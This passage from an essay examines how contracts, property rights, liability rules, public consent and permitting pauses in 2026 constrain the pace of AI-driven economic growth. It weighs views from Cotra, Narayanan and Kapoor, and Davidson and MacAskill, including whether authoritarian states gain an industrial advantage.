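Contracts are the clearest example of an economic dependency. Fortune reports that the three largest cloud companies added about $700 billion of contracted future revenue in two quarters. Suppliers and lenders spend money now because they expect courts to make customers pay later. Anthropic has made $895.4 billion of such commitments. If nobody could enforce them, chip makers and landlords would want far more of the money in advance, and Anthropic would have to grow more slowly. AI systems can draft contracts, but they depend on courts to enforce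 them.

Developers can use property rights to overcome local opposition. In Saline Township, Michigan, the local board voted against a large data centre. The developer sued, the township settled, and construction went ahead. Other developers have begun suing over refusals and have won some cases, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). The same legal system lets neighbours sue over noise and pollution, as they have over xAI's turbines, so developers cannot easily have its protection without the risk of such lawsuits.

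Liability rules determine who pays when something goes wrong, and insurers need to know that before they can set a price. In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage from an accident. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the companies' liability and promised government money beyond what insurers would pay. The industry then expanded. Clear liability rules for AI could likewise make some projects possible, though they would make others more expensive.

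Public consent is harder to buy. Developers can offer jobs, tax revenue or a sound wall, and some communities accept. The November votes suggest that many do not think the offers are good enough. Better AI does not obviously make consent easier to gain, and might make it harder if people lose their jobs to it.

These inputs matter as long as AI companies grow by trading with others. Cotra's self-sufficient AI would have no lenders, customers or neighbours, so it would not need courts or insurance. A government that owned all the factories might also need them less. But any such system would have to develop from today's economy, where a company needs a reliable lease to get its next data centre.

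### Weeks, years or decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect institutions to determine how quickly AI changes the economy for decades to come. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the much slower work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and regulators rightly demand more evidence where mistakes could kill people. On this view, a model can improve enormously in a year without the economy changing much.

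No American decision so far has come close to delaying data centres or model releases by decades. OpenAI lost a few weeks, Texas interrupted its permits for about two months, and New York's pause lasts at most a year. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about adoption, where the evidence supports them better. Most firms surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect from AI yet. Slow adoption could still hold back the economic loop, though it would matter less to research inside the AI companies, which can adopt their own models immediately.

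In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a delay of at most a couple of years within the AI industry, partly because the industry is not heavily regulated or consumer-facing. That still describes AI research fairly well, but it describes data centres less well than it did when she wrote it in January, before New York and Texas imposed their pauses. Taking over slow suppliers would not solve this, because buying a power company does not secure the consent of people who live near its turbines. Her limit of a couple of years is plausible for software but rather optimistic for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

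Texas quickly resumed permit reviews, and spending rose while cancellations were increasing. Both are consistent with Binder's view that competition makes restraint unstable. The ballot results are evidence against his view, since voters rejected the kind of development that is supposed to tempt them. They probably did so because residents put up with the noise and fear higher electricity bills, while most of the profits go elsewhere. A robot economy that doubled every year would bring far larger gains, and governments could share them more widely if they chose to.

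The events of 2026 are only weak evidence of how competition between countries would affect restraint. OpenAI held back a model despite strong competition, which shows that a company can delay a release for a few weeks. A limit on capabilities lasting several years would put much more pressure on American leaders if China kept developing more capable systems. American controls on chips might relieve some of that pressure by slowing China too.

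In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a state could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the race to build industry with it. A government that can ignore objections at public hearings should be able to build factories and power stations faster.

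Authoritarian states' freedom from local objections may not matter much yet, because China is building data centres and power supply quickly but is short of chips. Authoritarian states may also be worse at supplying some of the institutions that growth needs. Anthropic could raise more than $80 billion from the public partly because shareholders expect courts to protect what they own. Investors who fear that the state will seize a successful company will want a higher return or keep their money at home. The state can invest its own money instead, as China often does.

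If machines could make their own chips and needed little private capital, land and permission would be among the few things still scarce. A government that did not have to ask its citizens could provide both, so its advantage would grow.
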